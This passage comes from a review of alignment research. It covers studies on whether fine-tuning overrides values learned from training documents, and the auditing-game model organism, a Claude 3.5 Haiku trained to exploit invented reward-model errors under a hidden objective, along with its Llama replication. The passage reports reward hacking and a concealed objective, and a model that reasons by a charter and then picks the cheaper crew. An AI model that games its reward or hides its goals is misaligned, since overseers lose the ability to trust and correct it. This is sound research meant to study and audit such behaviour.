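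Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what happens when later training does oppose the documents. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about an invented shipping trade in which AI dispatchers assign work by a charter that ignores cost. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in a later test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

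Changing 164 of those examples to favor profit over the charter reduced the figure to 13%, a shift of 4.1 in log-odds. The model could still describe and endorse the charter in conversation about as well as before. In the reverse experiment, documents about profit produced a 92% preference for profit, and the same number of opposing examples reduced it to 46%.

The opposing examples made up only 2% of the fine-tuning data, but they were the only ones that distinguished the two motives. The other 98% fit both motives equally well, so they did not reinforce the charter. An assistant's knowledge of a fact may be similarly vulnerable if the only preference data about that fact reward agreeing with a user's mistake.

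The charter also had less influence when the researchers replaced SFT with reinforcement learning, even though the examples still fitted both motives. In tests on a Gemma model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control after SFT, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often cited the charter and then chose the cheaper crew. Most settings were run only once. Baines and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which the effects of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but also an OpenAI study in which the effects tended to disappear during reasoning training.

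None of these experiments measures how well confidence from pretraining survives. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine mixtures of pretraining text, then gave them all the same SFT. For each of 20 benchmarks, they checked whether the mixtures that produced the highest accuracy or confidence before SFT still did so afterward.

| Average correlation before and after SFT | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
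|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Confidence | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Accuracy carried over better in the larger model than in the smaller one, but confidence carried over less well. If this trend continues in larger models, a model could keep its knowledge while SFT rearranges the confidence that is supposed to protect it. However, each correlation rests on only nine mixtures, both models are tiny by current standards, and benchmark averages can't show which individual answers remained the most probable.

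### Teaching a model about the reward's errors

A model can also have information about the reward itself, which can make a flaw worse. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku for an exercise in which teams of auditors tried to discover its hidden objective. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 invented errors in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then used SFT and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of these errors, leaving out conversations where any of the other five could apply.

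The model also exploited those five, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. It even followed new reward-model preferences that were described only in news articles in the prompt. It had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models favor, and it got those beliefs from the documents. Knowledge from the documents thus extended the effect of a flawed reward to errors the reward didn't contain.

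After training on the documents alone, the model exploited the errors about as often as the original Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rate rose substantially only during the fine-tuning that rewarded exploitation, so the experiment doesn't show that training on descriptions of a reward's flaws is enough to make a model exploit them. The researchers also invented the errors and deliberately rewarded the model for exploiting dozens of them, so ordinary training may not produce the same general habit.

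Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with the same documents, but replaced the original SFT and reinforcement learning with DPO, pairing responses that exploited many of the errors with responses that exploited few. DPO again increased exploitation of both the trained and the held-out errors. They also found a feature that was active both when the model exploited various errors and when it processed the documents describing them, which suggests that the model had connected the two. SFT on the high-reward responses alone did not generalize to the held-out errors, so the documents led to this generalization only in combination with some kinds of training.
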